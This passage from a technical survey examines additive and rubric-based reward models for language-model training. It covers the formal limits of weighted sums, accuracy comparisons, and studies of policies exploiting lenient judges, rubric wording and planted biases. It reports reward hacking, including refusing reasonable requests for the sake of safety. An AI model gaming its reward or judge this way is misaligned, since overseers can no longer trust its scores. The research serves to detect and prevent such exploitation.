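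Their first two results, on estimating people's preferences and on ranking answers, depend on how one comparison can restrict others. In a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂, suppose an answer that scores 1 and 2 on the two criteria beats one that scores 2 and 1. Then w₁ + 2w₂ is greater than 2w₁ + w₂, so w₂ is greater than w₁. The model must therefore also rank (2, 3) above (3, 2). A person might not, for example because clarity matters more in weak answers and accuracy matters more in strong ones. Models that use curves avoid this restriction, but they cannot fit the table above. Kitch and Shah then construct a larger table, with four levels per criterion, that neither these models nor models that multiply the criteria's curves together in any combination can fit.

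They use the larger table to show that there are preferences none of these models can learn well. For every scale with at least four levels, there is a preference function on which even the best model has an average squared error above a fixed constant. They describe this error as equal to random guessing "up to a constant factor", but the constant in the proof is tiny. The proof fills a large grid with copies of the four-by-four table. In each copy, the model must get wrong, or score as a tie, at least one comparison between two values that differ by at least 1/12 of the scale. It does this with the least error by moving each value 1/24 toward the other, which adds 2 × (1/24)² = 1/288 to the total squared error over the sixteen cells. Allowing for grids that don't divide evenly by four, the proof guarantees an average squared error of at least 1/18,432, or a typical error of about 0.007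 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They show a similar result for ranking. For scales with at least three levels, some preference function makes every generalised additive model, with or without a rescaled total, misrank a fixed share of all pairs. Their construction guarantees that about one pair in 81 is misranked, whereas random guessing would misrank half. In the small table, if accuracy contributes 0, 1 and 3.5 for its three levels and clarity contributes 0, 3 and 4.2, the sum ranks 35 of the 36 pairs correctly and reverses only the answers valued at 2 and 3.

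These are worst cases. Kitch and Shah chose the preferences to be as awkward as possible, and their theorems do not show how often people have such preferences. The theorems also give only a lower bound on the error, so some preference functions may be much harder to fit than the proofs establish. Even a small average error can still be a problem for a reward model, because optimisation favours the answers that the model overrates, however rare they were in the data.

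Their simulations give larger figures. They generated noisy scores on two criteria with five levels each, and compared linear regression with a method that assumes little beyond the rule that a higher score on a criterion is never worse. When the true value was the lower of the two weighted scores, linear regression's error was about 1.2 times the other method's with 50 ratings and more than 13 times with 1,000. Linear regression stopped improving at around 400 ratings. But part of that gap comes from fitting a straight line to each criterion. In another simulation, the true value was a product of positive scores, which a sum could have matched exactly if each score had first been transformed by a curve and the total then rescaled.

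There is also some evidence that people do not simply add scores. Kitch and Shah cite a qualitative study by Keswani and colleagues in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules to decide which patients should receive kidneys. But a curve applied to one component can represent a threshold on that component, so this count does not show how many participants' rules involved interactions between components. Kitch and Shah's own data on hotel ratings and peer reviews are more relevant to how much accuracy a simple model loses.

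Their last result is that a linear fit can rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance, even when there is no noise in the data. In the example from their proof, an answer is worth 0.25 if it meets only the first criterion, nothing if it meets only the second, and 1 if it meets both. Suppose the data contain no answers that meet only the second. The regression then gives the first criterion a weight of 0.25 and the second 0.75. These weights fit every observation perfectly, but a reader would conclude that the second criterion matters three times as much as the first, even though an answer that meets only the second is worth nothing.

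The weights can also differ when the two criteria play identical roles. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it both gives the right dose and explains the risk, and 0 otherwise. If 300 answers give only the right dose, 100 explain only the risk, and 100 do both, a linear fit without a constant term gives the dose a weight of 0.14 and the explanation a weight of 0.43. The dose gets the lower weight because more of the answers worth 0 include it.

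Kitch and Shah apply the point to a study in which two groups of experts appeared to weigh novelty and feasibility differently. They show that interactions and unbalanced samples could have produced that pattern, but not that they did. Their advice also applies when comparing the weights of reward models trained on different datasets, since a difference in weights may come from the answers in the data rather than from the values of the people who judged them.

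### Interactions hidden inside an additive formula

Enouen and Liu's definition always refers to a particular set of inputs, so a reward can be additive in its component scores without being additive in the qualities people care about. This can happen in two places.

One is inside a component that a neural network scores. Return to the four values for right, wrong, hedged and confident answers, and add a third component called helpfulness. Suppose the judge gives helpfulness a 1 when an answer is both right and confident and a 0 otherwise. The following sum then reproduces all four values exactly:

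R = 2 + 4 × right − 2 × confident + 6 × helpful

The wrong answers get 2 and 0, the hedged right answer gets 6, and the confident right answer gets 2 + 4 − 2 + 6 = 10. There is no interaction between the three scores, because the helpfulness score already includes all of it.

This makes the reward more accurate but harder to interpret. An auditor who saw a weight of −2 on confidence would conclude that the model discourages confidence, but making a right answer more confident raises its reward by 4. The auditor's reading assumes that helpfulness stays the same while confidence changes, but with this judge, changing a right answer's confidence always changes its helpfulness score too. Hidden interactions are most likely in broad components such as helpfulness or overall quality, because a judge has to consider everything else in the answer to score them. To find these interactions, an auditor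 would have to edit the text of an answer, for example to make it more confident, and record how all the scores change.

The gate, which sets the weights, can also introduce an interaction between scores. If a gate could read the answer, it could give confidence a weight of 4 when the answer is right and −2 when it is wrong. The formula would still look like a weighted sum, but the weight on confidence would depend on whether the answer is right.

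ArmoRM's gate takes only the prompt as input, which prevents this. But such a gate can learn how often answers to similar prompts are right. Suppose it could also output negative weights, unlike ArmoRM's. The best weight on confidence would be 3.4 on easy questions, where 90% of answers are right, and −0.8 on hard ones, where 20% are right. Across all prompts, the reward would then seem to favour confidence where answers tend to be right and caution where they tend to be wrong. But on any one prompt, the weight on confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. A confident mistake on an easy question would receive the full 3.4 points, and an auditor who examined only averages over many prompts could miss it.

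### Balanced answers and randomised policies

A weighted sum can also fail to select an answer that is reasonably good on every component. For example, a prompt that carries some risk might get three answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

All three answers are Pareto optimal, which means that no other answer is at least as good on both components and better on one. But no choice of weights selects C. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the rewards of A and B always average 0.5, so at least one of them gets 0.5 or more, while C always gets 0.45. If C had scored 0.55 on both components, any weight on helpfulness between about 0.44 and 0.56 would have selected it.

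On a plot of the two scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to moving a straight line outwards across the plot, at an angle set by the weights, and choosing the last point it touches. That point is never C, so no choice of weights can select it. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives this as the reason weighted sums miss solutions wherever the boundary of the best available trade-offs curves inwards. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the problem well known. Weighted sums are still by far the most popular way to combine several objectives in reinforcement learning, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

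Failing to select C is a fault only if people want balance. If their values are additive, A or B is the better answer, and the sum correctly ranks it first. If the value of an answer is instead its helpfulness times its safety, C scores 0.20 and the other two score 0.09 each. Preferring C here is a sign that helpfulness and safety interact.

The situation changes when a policy may choose at random, as language models do when they generate text. A policy that gives answer A half the time and B the other half averages 0.5 on both components, which beats C's 0.45 on both. Varying the proportions of A and B can produce any point on the line between them, so the boundary no longer curves inwards. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, cite an earlier proof that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random. They show by example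 that this fails if a policy must always take the same action in the same situation. Best-of-n selection resembles the second case, since it always returns the highest-scoring candidate.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* nevertheless argues that the problem is particularly serious in reinforcement learning, because the relation between a policy's parameters and its scores is highly nonlinear. This nonlinearity may make a good policy harder to find, but it does not show that the boundary curves inwards once the policy can represent every mixture.

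Qiu and colleagues describe a different problem with random policies, a lack of control. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of the two earn 0.5, so an even mixture scores no better than giving A every time. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.51 makes A strictly best, and lowering it to 0.49 makes B strictly best. A developer therefore could not obtain a particular balance of A and B by adjusting the weights.

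The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy softens these jumps. With a penalty of β times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the three answers start out equally likely, the weights are equal and β is 0.1, the trained policy gives A and B 38% of the time each and C 23%, down from a third.

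The even mixture of A and B is also balanced only on average. Half the users get a helpful but unsafe answer, and the other half get a safe one that hardly helps. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the developer combines the components before or after averaging over answers. *gTLO* (2022) describes the usual aim in this field as maximising the scalarised expected return, which means averaging each component first and then combining the averages. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it does for a product. The mixture scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if averaging comes first, but only 0.09 if the product is taken for each answer and then averaged. C scores 0.20 either way, which is below the mixture in the first case and above it in the second. When each answer has to be both safe and useful, the second calculation is the relevant one, because a user sees a single answer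 and not the average.

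## Measuring what the readable structure costs in accuracy

An additive reward model can lose accuracy in two ways, and researchers usually report both losses as one figure. The model scores an answer only on its named components, so any quality they leave out doesn't affect the score. It also adds the component scores, so it can't represent interactions between them.

To separate the two losses in accuracy, a developer would train three reward models from the same base model on the same data. The first would be an ordinary reward model that could use anything in the text. The second would take only the component scores as input but could combine them in any way. The third would add the same scores. If the three predicted 80%, 77% and 76% of people's choices correctly, using only the named components would lower accuracy by three percentage points, and adding their scores would lower it by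 one more.

With unlimited data, neither drop in accuracy could be negative, because each model could reproduce anything the next one does. With limited data, a more restricted model can be more accurate, since it has fewer ways to fit accidents of its training sample. The readable model can also have an unfair advantage if a stronger language model supplies its component scores, because they give it information that the ordinary model lacks.

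Most tests of readable reward models compare an ordinary model with an additive one, which gives the two costs combined.

### Readable and ordinary reward models compared

Go and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison. They used Flan-T5-XL to answer their thirteen questions and also retrained it as an ordinary reward model on the same preference data. Each reward model then picked the best of 16 answers written by a smaller language model. Claude 2 judged whether each pick was better than a random answer from the same 16.

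On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the compositional model's picks won 74.2% of the time and the ordinary model's won 58.8%. On SHP, a dataset of Reddit replies, the figures were 58.0% and 56.4%. The first gap is more than three times its standard error, but the second could easily be noise. When GPT-3.5 answered the questions, the compositional model's win rates rose to 81.0% on HH-RLHF and 67.2% on SHP, though these results come from a single run.

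The readable structure did not measurably reduce accuracy on either dataset. But the two reward models also differ in how they use Flan-T5-XL. The readable one uses the unmodified model's answers to questions, while the opaque one retrains it to output a score. Some of the readable model's advantage on HH-RLHF may come from questioning a language model instead of retraining it, and an opaque model that used the same questions might have the same advantage.

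Li and colleagues tested ENCORE, their model with ten safety rules, against ordinary reward models on the safety tasks in RewardBench. They repeated the experiment with two base models. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the right answer.

| Reward model | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default starting weights | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary, weights from an existing reward model | 82.7 | 79.3 |
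| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Ten rules, learned gate | 86.0 | – |
| Ten rules, entropy weights | 88.5 | 83.1 |

The ten-rule models also started from existing reward models, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Ten equally weighted rules scored 2.8 points above it with one base model and 1.6 below it with the other. Entropy weights beat the baseline with both base models.

The low scores in the first row come mostly from one of the five tasks, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. On that task, the ordinary model chose the right answer only 13.6% of the time with Llama-3.1 and 27.2% with Llama-3. It had apparently learned to prefer refusals whether or not the request was harmful. A model that must work through ten named rules is less able to use such a shortcut. But it also had better labels, because a 70-billion-parameter language model had rated every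 training answer on all ten rules, while the ordinary models learned only which answer people preferred.

ArmoRM's results are harder to interpret. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024, while the ordinary reward model that supplied its frozen network scored 83.6. ArmoRM did much better on difficult chat prompts (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and slightly worse on easier chat prompts (96.9 against 99.4). Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design of the heads and the gate.

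The gain must come from the gate, the extra data or better generalisation, because adding the heads cannot explain it by itself. Each head is a linear function of the same hidden state that the ordinary model's output layer uses. With fixed weights, the sum of the heads would also be linear in that state, so it could hardly fit the original preference data better than an output layer trained on those data. Wang and colleagues fitted the heads to ratings from eight datasets and the gate to preferences from ten, and they did not test the changes to the model and data one at a time.

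### Where the readable models stand on a harder test

*RewardBench 2* (2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. In most categories, a reward model has to pick the best of four answers instead of two. ArmoRM scores 66.5 on this benchmark. Skywork's reward model of the same size, which is not built from named components, scores 71.8. QRM, a later model that also combines attribute scores, scores 70.7.

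ArmoRM beats Skywork on mathematics, by 66.1 to 60.1, but trails by 12 points on safety and by more than 17 on a category that tests whether answers stay on topic. The age of ArmoRM's training data may matter as much as its structure. These comparisons date from 2025, so they don't show how either model compares with current reward models.

SARM, which adds up features from a sparse autoencoder, did better. Zhang and colleagues report that the version that keeps the lower half of an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 used as a judge. Skywork is the natural baseline, because its developers published the preference data that SARM learned from. SARM beat Skywork by 1.8 points, and most of that lead comes from prompts with several equally good answers, where SARM scored 79.6 and Skywork 71.7. Two versions built from a 3-billion-parameter model scored only 62.5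 and 64.2.

The best test of the cost would be a comparison with an ordinary reward model built from the same half of the network. Zhang and colleagues instead replaced the pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, which lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4. Pretrained features worked better than random ones, but the result doesn't show whether they worked as well as unrestricted ones.

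Another of their experiments gives better evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using few features. In the smaller model, raising the number of features that could be active at once from 48 to 240 raised the score only from 62.0 to 62.9. If limiting each answer to 48 features had discarded much useful information, allowing five times as many should have helped more.

The accuracy figures in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* cannot measure either loss in accuracy, because the paper's preference labels were a weighted sum of the ten concept scores.

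### Rubrics compared with direct judgment

A checklist written for each prompt allows a cleaner comparison, because the same language model can judge answers with and without it. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on six preference benchmarks in *From Structure to Validity*. Their simplest rubrics came from a language model that saw only the prompt.

These rubrics lowered accuracy on three benchmarks and raised it on the other three. The largest loss was 4.8 percentage points, on RewardBench's easier chat prompts, and the largest gain was 6.4 points, on its difficult chat prompts. Average accuracy across all six benchmarks was 67.1% with and without a rubric.

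Better criteria changed the result. Qian and colleagues developed a method that breaks broad requirements into narrower criteria, tests these on six sample answers of varying quality, and keeps those that separate the samples and on which two judges agree. Its rubrics beat direct judgment on all six benchmarks and averaged 71.2%. The method uses far more computation than a single judgment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. But it does show that how much accuracy is lost by judging answers through named criteria depends heavily on the criteria chosen.

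A short list of concepts may be enough to predict many existing labels. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* analyses six widely used preference datasets and finds that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in each. But one such concept is whether an answer has several paragraphs and headers. A readable model may therefore lose little accuracy either because its components capture what makes an answer good or because raters often reward surface features that are easy to name.

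### Adding scores compared with combining them freely

Researchers can measure the second loss of accuracy, which comes from summing the component scores, by keeping the scores fixed and changing only how they combine them. One alternative to a sum is a decision tree. Li (2025) trains such trees on the five human ratings in HelpSteer2 to predict which of two answers various language models prefer. A tree can split on correctness first and use verbosity only when neither answer is clearly more correct, so the effect of verbosity depends on correctness. Comparing such a tree with a weighted sum of the same five ratings would measure the loss directly.

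Kitch and Shah ran this kind of comparison on hotel ratings and peer reviews. Their flexible method requires only that the overall score never fall when the score on a criterion rises. It includes a penalty that pulls the result towards a linear function, and they use held-out data to set its strength.

The largest effects they measured reliably were on Tripadvisor, where travellers rated each hotel overall and on value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality, all from one to five stars. For 332,349 reviews from 2019, linear regression had an average squared error of 0.245 on reviews held out from fitting, and the flexible method had 0.217, which is 11.6% lower. The typical error, however, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47 stars. For business, couples and family trips, squared error fell by about 8%.

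Much of the remaining error comes from travellers who gave a hotel the same six ratings but different overall scores. No function of the six ratings can predict those differences. To estimate this part of the error, Kitch and Shah fitted the best nondecreasing function to the held-out reviews themselves, which left an error of 0.204. Subtracting that from each method's error gives a reducible error of 0.041 for linear regression and 0.013 for the flexible method, a reduction of 69%. The reduction was between 54% and 61% for the three types of trip.

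Both percentages describe the same improvement of 0.028. That improvement is small for predicting what the next traveller will say. The reducible error matters more for a reward model, because random disagreement between labellers tends to average out over many examples, while a systematic error in the fitted function remains and a policy can exploit it.

Neural networks and boosted decision trees restricted to nondecreasing functions also had lower reducible errors than linear regression on all four datasets, so the gain doesn't depend on one algorithm. Some of the gain comes from curves in individual criteria rather than interactions. With the other ratings at three stars, raising service from one star to two made a large difference, but raising it from four to five made almost none. An additive model with a curve for each criterion could capture that pattern. Kitch and Shah did not include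 such a model, so the 54% to 69% figure combines the effects of curves and interactions.

They found clearer evidence of interactions in 75,859 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and from 0 to 10 overall. One extra point on a criterion raised the fitted overall score by about 0.4 when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. Of all the settings they tried, the fully linear model had the highest held-out error, and applying no pull towards linearity worked best.

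A sum might still rank these papers well. If each extra point in the total is worth more when the total is high, every criterion will seem to matter more in strong papers. Rescaling the total would account for that without changing the papers' ranking.

The flexible method had no clear advantage on smaller datasets. On ICLR reviews from 2023 to 2025, it reduced prediction error by 1.8% to 4.5%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On 3,850 evaluations of engineering designs, it made essentially no difference. Kitch and Shah suspect that these datasets were too small.

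Using the wrong formula to combine criteria may hurt accuracy more when predicting language models' scores than people's, because the models apply their own formula more consistently. When GPT-4o reviewed ICLR papers from 2024, predicting its overall scores from the three criteria left an average squared error of 0.32, compared with 1.25 for human reviewers. With less noise in the labels, a wrong formula accounts for a larger share of the remaining error. GPT-4o's scores also showed signs of an interaction between the criteria. Better presentation had diminishing returns when the other two criteria were at 2, and increasing returns when they were at 3. For human reviewers, the relationship was close to linear in both cases.

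Qian and colleagues' October 2026 study seems to support the opposite conclusion. They compared four ways of turning the same judge's verdicts on the same criteria into a total. The simplest weighted each criterion by an importance score from 1 to 5. The others grouped the criteria into a hierarchy, used a weighting scheme from earlier work, or did both. Accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another, and no method was consistently better than the simplest.

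These results show that the choice of weights made little difference, but they don't test whether the criteria should be added at all. As described, all four methods give each criterion a share of the total, and a weighted average of weighted averages is also a weighted sum, so none of them could make an explanation count only when the answer is right.

### Why a few weights can generalise well

An additive model is often wrong in form but easy to estimate. In ordinary linear regression, fitting k coefficients to N observations adds roughly

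σ² · k / N

to the average squared error on new data, where σ² is the variance of the noise. A sum of fourteen components fitted to 1,000 observations therefore adds about 0.014σ². Including an interaction for each of the 91 pairs raises this to 0.105σ². The interactions would have to remove an error of at least 0.091σ² to be worth including. With 20,000 observations they would need to remove only about 0.005σ², which fits Kitch and Shah's finding that flexibility helped most clearly in their largest datasets.

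Combining the scores without a fixed formula takes even more data. Kitch and Shah prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the error of their method shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of criteria. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as much data with two criteria, 64 times as much with six, and more than 500,000 times as much with ArmoRM's nineteen. When the true function is linear, linear regression needs only twice as much. The slow rate is guaranteed even for the hardest preferences, and the method can learn simpler ones faster.

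Go and colleagues tested how much their reward models depended on the training sample. They trained two ordinary models and two compositional ones, using separate sets of 10,000 examples within each pair. One model of each pair picked the best of up to 256 answers, and the researchers measured how much lower the other model scored that pick. The gap was much larger for the ordinary models. The researchers attribute the compositional models' consistency to their having only fourteen trainable coefficients.

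However, both compositional models got their component scores from the same language model. If that language model overrated the factual accuracy of confident answers, both compositional models would make the same mistake, and their agreement would not reveal it.

In a second experiment, Go and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true, or "gold", measure of quality and trained new reward models on its choices. As each new model chose from more candidate answers, the score it gave its pick rose further above the gold model's score for that answer. The gap was smaller for the compositional models and started to widen at a larger number of candidates. By the bound given earlier, picking the best of 256 answers produces a KL divergence of at most about 4.5, so this experiment tested milder optimisation than many training runs involve.

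### How a small average loss can hide a large failure

Even for ordinary reward models, accuracy on fixed answers does not reliably predict training results. *RewardBench 2* reports experiments with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Some reward models had started from a different model than the policy or learned from different prompts. They scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n selection, but PPO produced worse policies with them.

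*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on benchmarks with how well they perform in practice, on tasks where users want different things. Rankings on its own benchmark had a correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, while two earlier benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. These values appear to come from ranking only about six models, which would make them imprecise, but they give little reason to choose a reward model by its benchmark score alone.

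One source of the gap for sums is that good qualities usually occur together. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes in its theory that better answers tend to be more helpful, correct and coherent at the same time. When that holds, a sum can do well on ordinary answers because the combinations of qualities it gets wrong are rare.

In the earlier example, confidence helps right answers and harms wrong ones. When the four combinations of right or wrong and confident or hedged are equally common, the best-fitting sum has an average squared error of 2.25. Suppose instead that 96% of answers are either right and confident or wrong and hedged.

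| Answer | Share of the data | True value | Value in the best-fitting sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 48% | 2 | 1.88 |
| Wrong, confident | 2% | 0 | 2.88 |
| Right, hedged | 2% | 6 | 8.88 |
| Right, confident | 48% | 10 | 9.88 |

The average squared error falls to 0.35, although the interaction is as strong as before. If a benchmark drew pairs of different kinds from this mixture, the sum would rank about 96% of them correctly. Its only mistake would be ranking confident errors above hedged ones.

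If the policy always gets a question wrong and 4% of its answers are confident, the best of 16 candidates under this reward will be a confident error 48% of the time, and the best of 64 will be one 93% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make a rare mistake even more common than this selection does, because a combination that hardly appeared in the preference data can become common during training.

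## How trained models exploit individual criteria

If a judge sometimes credits answers for a criterion they don't meet, training makes the policy more likely to write answers that get this undeserved credit, so the judge's mistakes can become more common. This can happen even when the criterion is well chosen and clearly worded.

### Checking the judge against a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. They ran the training twice for each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with a stronger judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

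On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its mistakes were too generous. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. Generous mistakes are more dangerous than strict ones because a policy can earn reward from them.

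To track such mistakes during training, the researchers compared answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They defined the exploitation rate as

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not accept it 25 steps earlier. The following example uses invented figures to show the calculation for one prompt.

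| Criterion | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose | 5 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Explains the main risk | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Says when to repeat the blood test | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Shows the calculation | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |

The last three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 9. The explanation of the risk is the only one that all three panel members reject, so the exploitation rate is 4/9, or 44%. Under a majority rule, the calculation would also count and the rate would be 67%, so requiring a unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative.

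| Subject | GPT-4o-mini as judge, start to end of training | GPT-OSS-120B as judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

The panel judged most of the new credit late in training to be undeserved with the weak judge, while the share of undeserved credit showed no upward trend with the strong judge. This share can rise because there are more wrong credits or because real improvements run out, and the panel's scores suggest that improvements did run out. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising until about the end of the run.

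HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed the same course. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate in medicine for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

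The results for the strong judge are harder to interpret, because the panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared every model with human experts' verdicts using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Since the strong judge was about as accurate as the panel members, some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's errors. Each combination of subject and judge also had only one training run.

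### How a judge comes to give undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits, which the researchers sorted into three kinds. One criterion in their data requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table shows invented answers that a judge might wrongly credit with meeting this criterion.

| Mistake | Share of wrong credits | Example of an answer |
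|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Haemoglobin levels fall even though the body makes more red cells." |
| Accepting a related topic or concept as the claim | 29.4% | "Blood volume changes in pregnancy, so doctors check for anaemia." |

The first answer leaves out the dilution. The second implies that plasma must increase faster but doesn't state it. The third is only about the same subject.

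The judge gave the partial credits despite an explicit instruction to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should help, but RubricHub's method already calls for criteria that test one thing each, and it evidently still produced many compound ones.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds of error were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model. The classification method may have contributed to the similarity, since GPT-5.4 described every failure and a smaller version of it assigned the categories.

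*MetaRubric* (2026) tests for undeserved credit more directly, by editing the answers. GPT-5.5 took 1,000 answers that had passed during training and deleted everything needed to meet the criterion, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. This test needs no panel, but it depends on the editing model removing all the relevant content.

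### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Grading every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose another measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

At each checkpoint, they show the policy a prompt together with its rubric and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

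gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with the rubric)

Suppose the averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it. The gap is −0.30, so removing the rubric makes each token about 26% less probable on average. If the gap later shrinks to −0.12, removing the rubric makes each token about 11% less probable. A gap closer to zero means that the policy's ordinary answers have become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric.

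Those rubric-guided answers are a good standard because they are much better than the ordinary ones. In medicine, the untrained policy earned a panel reward of 0.75 when given the rubric and 0.25 without it, so it could already meet most of the criteria when they were provided.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Both rise for much of a run, which makes a high correlation likely, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no indication that training should stop.

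Longer answers don't seem to explain the result. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing only with the weak judge. The measure doesn't identify which criteria the policy is exploiting. It also uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't detect faults in the rubric.

### Exploiting the wording of a criterion

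Sometimes the judge applies a criterion correctly and the problem is its wording. Shan and Shao use the term "linguistic reward hacking" for answers that satisfy a criterion's literal wording but not its intended meaning.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric that a policy could exploit. The rubric grades answers to a question about the usual age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. One criterion requires two names for the condition to appear at least twice each, and another requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A policy could meet the first criterion by repeating the names, and even a perfect judge would have to give it the points.

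Shan and Shao describe three forms of linguistic reward hacking. A policy may pad its answers so they seem complete, repeat words from the rubric (for example, by claiming to have ensured safety), or satisfy one criterion at the expense of another, as when it refuses reasonable requests for the sake of safety. The third form depends more on how the reward balances its components than on their wording.

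They present this account as a synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding. Some of their evidence also fits the definition poorly. Their case study of superficial matching consists of the three kinds of mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but in those cases the judge was too lenient and accepted answers that didn't meet even the literal wording.

The survey also proposes a way to detect changes in how a judge applies a criterion. It compares the judge's current scores on a fixed set of answers with its original scores and subtracts their correlation from 1. The measure could reveal a problem when the judge is being retrained. But a judge that never changes would give those answers the same scores, apart from random variation, so the measure would stay near zero however much the policy exploited the judge.

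### Planting a known bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or exactly when the policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

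where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a specific format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on the total, while the researchers tracked the two parts separately.

The researchers tested each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the format in the health task, and they suspect that the policy produced these too rarely to learn from the bonus.

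The table gives the step at which exploitation began, meaning that the gap between the total and the ordinary score was widening and a high share of top-scoring answers had the feature. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a value below 1 means it was more common in unsuccessful answers. The last column is the IFBench score for the instruction task and the HealthBench score for the health task.

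| Task | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
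| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

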